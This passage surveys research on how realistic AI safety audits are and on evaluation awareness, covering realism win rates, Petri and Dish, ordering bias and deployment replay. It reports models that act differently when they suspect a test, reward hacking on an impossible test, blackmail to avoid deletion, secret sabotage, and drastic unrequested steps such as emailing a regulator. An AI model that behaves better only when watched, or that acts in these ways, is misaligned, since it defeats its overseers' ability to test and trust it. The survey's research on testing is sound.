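Counting how often a model says it suspects a test misses the cases where it notices the test but doesn't mention it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead used the *realism win rate*. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so an audit that the judge cannot distinguish from real use would score 50%.

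The auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to build on. In five scenarios, a user asked the model to fix a bug without altering the tests the program had to pass, one of which was impossible. With 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 per condition, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of *reward hacking*, here cheating to get past the impossible test, did not change significantly. However, with samples of this size, chance alone can shift the difference between two rates by up to about 20 points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable change.

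Real material helped much less when the situation itself looked suspicious. In a scenario about shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with real material alone. It rose to 15.0% when Kissane and colleagues rewrote only the seed instruction, and to 19.3% when they did both. The judge also rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones.

Better-written user messages did not solve the problem either. In a companion experiment on flattery, researchers gave the auditor a tool that imitated real users' prompts. The realism win rate for the opening message rose from 23% to 47%, but the full conversations looked no more realistic because their storylines were still too neat and their subject matter harmful. The simulated customers were similarly believable one message at a time but not across many conversations.

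### More computation for each action

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) let the auditor revise each action before sending it. The auditor drafts four versions. A copy of the model under test criticises each version for realism, the auditor revises it, and they repeat this once. The copy then picks the most realistic version.

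With 149 seed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 2% to only 7%, and GPT-5.5's from 1% to only 6%. The same model helped write each audit and then judged its realism, so some of the gain may reflect what that particular model rates as realistic. Its ratings are still the relevant ones, because it is the model that might change its behaviour.

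Some audits drifted from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, because its criticism often strayed from what the audit was supposed to test.

Petri 3.0, whose development Anthropic has handed to the non-profit Meridian Labs, separates the auditor from the model under test so that researchers can adjust each independently. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on, Dish, that runs the model inside its real production software, so the auditor no longer has to invent the system prompt or the tools. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding audits, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant, and the models voiced awareness of being tested about as often as before.

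Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real coding sessions, so that the task itself could not reveal the audit. Even then, neither method on its own reached a win rate of 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to parity on ordinary tasks with older models. The studies built their audits differently, but newer models are probably also better at recognising a simulation.

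### A measure that depends on the order

The realism win rate also depends on the order of the transcripts. When Menon compared ten audits with ten real conversations, judges favoured whichever transcript came second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. An evaluator who changed the order between two experiments could therefore produce an apparent gain as large as the 28 points that Kissane and colleagues measured with Sonnet 4.5. Order is unlikely to explain their improvement, since voiced awareness also fell and separate realism ratings improved.

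Menon then had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. Every real conversation received a higher average rating than every audit, which implies a win rate of 0% for the audits. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, even with the order balanced, the audits won 28% to 45% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. A model in an audit sees only one conversation, which favours rating transcripts separately. But nobody asks the model during the audit whether the conversation is real, so neither method measures what it spontaneously believes.

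Ahlqvist and colleagues treat how often a model voices suspicion as a lower bound on its evaluation awareness, and its ability to recognise tests when asked as close to an upper bound. The gap between the two is wide. GPT-5.5 rarely voiced suspicion, but when asked, it picked out the ordinary Petri audit in about 99% of pairs.

### More misbehaviour in some models, less in others

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment, more realistic audits raised the score for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered it in GPT-5.5. A second experiment used Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor and 11 rounds of revision. The table gives its results, in percent, before and after the revisions.

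| Model under test | Realism win rate | Voiced awareness | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 → 83 | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 35 | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 → 11 | 19 → under 1 | 14 → 16 |

Sonnet 4.6 looks safer than Opus 4.7 in the ordinary audits and slightly less safe in the realistic ones. The differences are too small to establish that the ranking reverses, but they show that realism can affect some models more than others, which can change how they rank.

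The table does not prove that suspicion had been restraining the models. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 almost stopped voicing suspicion, but only Haiku's behaviour became much worse. The revised audits were also longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the models faced different situations. In ordinary audits, the simulated user often announced a harmful aim and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the revised audits, the harm was part of routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

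GPT-5.5's improvement has a similar explanation. Much of its concerning behaviour in ordinary audits was taking drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach anyone responsible. The realistic audits no longer combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

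Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested, while keeping the scenario the same, give better evidence of how suspicion affects behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes two such experiments. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research removed signs of this awareness from a model's written reasoning, and misbehaviour increased. Anthropic got the same result by suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness in one of its models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also reports that inserting awareness reduced covert harmful behaviour. Ordinary tests therefore probably overstate how safe these models are, although such interventions can also disturb a model in other ways.

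Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* analyses Gemini's reasoning in three sets of tests, including one in which an AI can avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it took the situation for a trap or a safety test, but more often when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play without consequences. The researchers conclude that such tests may give neither an upper nor a lower bound on misbehaviour in real use.

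These results are correlations, and a scenario that looks like a puzzle may invite cheating for other reasons. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found no clear link between voiced suspicion and sabotage in one scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite an audit of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero once the environment was more realistic and the prompts contained fewer nudges to misbehave, though the reduction in nudges alone could explain the drop.

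Recent system cards leave the same uncertainty. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report more misaligned behaviour when researchers reduce the models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

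### Auditors that steer towards trouble

Petri's auditors do not behave like a random sample of users. Anthropic notes that the absolute scores depend on the largely arbitrary number of seed instructions that invite a given behaviour. Branching also raises the share of audits that contain a failure. If a model misbehaves in 10% of branches and each audit has eight independent branches, about 57% of audits will contain at least one failure (1 − 0.9⁸). Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average over branches.

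The auditor can also turn a harmless task into a provocative one. In Souly and colleagues' study, one task was to improve a model's mathematics. An auditor told to find misalignment changed this to training a model to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused. When the researchers removed the instruction to find misalignment, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, so the instruction had biased the two models' results in opposite directions.

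A dramatic story may prompt a model to act dramatically even when nothing is wrong. In Anthropic's first Petri tests, some models tried to expose a company whose "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following familiar storylines more than trying to prevent harm.

If audit scores are read as failure rates in ordinary use, they will usually make a model look worse than it is. But heavier pressure does not guarantee a higher score, because the model may refuse a blunt request where a subtle one would succeed. In the formula for adversarial traffic, a perfect search would never underestimate the failure rate. An audit can underestimate it, because the auditor searches imperfectly and the model may recognise the auditor.

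Audits of this kind are also a weak basis for ranking models. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version that would make it fail. They ran each model 20 times and warn that this is too few for a ranking. *Improving petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor normally improvises a new environment for each run, so repeated runs may not be the same test.

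### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI returned to a form of replay to estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count undesired behaviour in the new answers. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic to check the forecast.

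Replay works better here than in driving because the new model writes only one answer. The user's earlier messages are real, and the simulation ends before the user would have to react. Replay therefore cannot show how the new model would respond to several rounds of pressure after its first answer.

The method largely removes the signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The forecasts for several GPT-5 models had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

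In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replay with tests built from real prompts that had previously caused failures. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the tests built from past failures did so in 7. This supports the view that provocative tests are a poor guide to ordinary use, although the comparison did not include Petri's auditors.

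For GPT-5.4, replay beat a simpler method, assuming that nothing would change, in only 11 of 20 categories. In the worst case, it predicted that a model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked.

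Outside researchers cannot see a company's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats. OpenAI found that 95% of the rates measured this way were within about a factor of 11 of the real ones. That is too imprecise to compare two similar models but precise enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one.

Replay also needs too many conversations to find the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, whereas an auditor can create, on the first attempt, the situation that might cause it.
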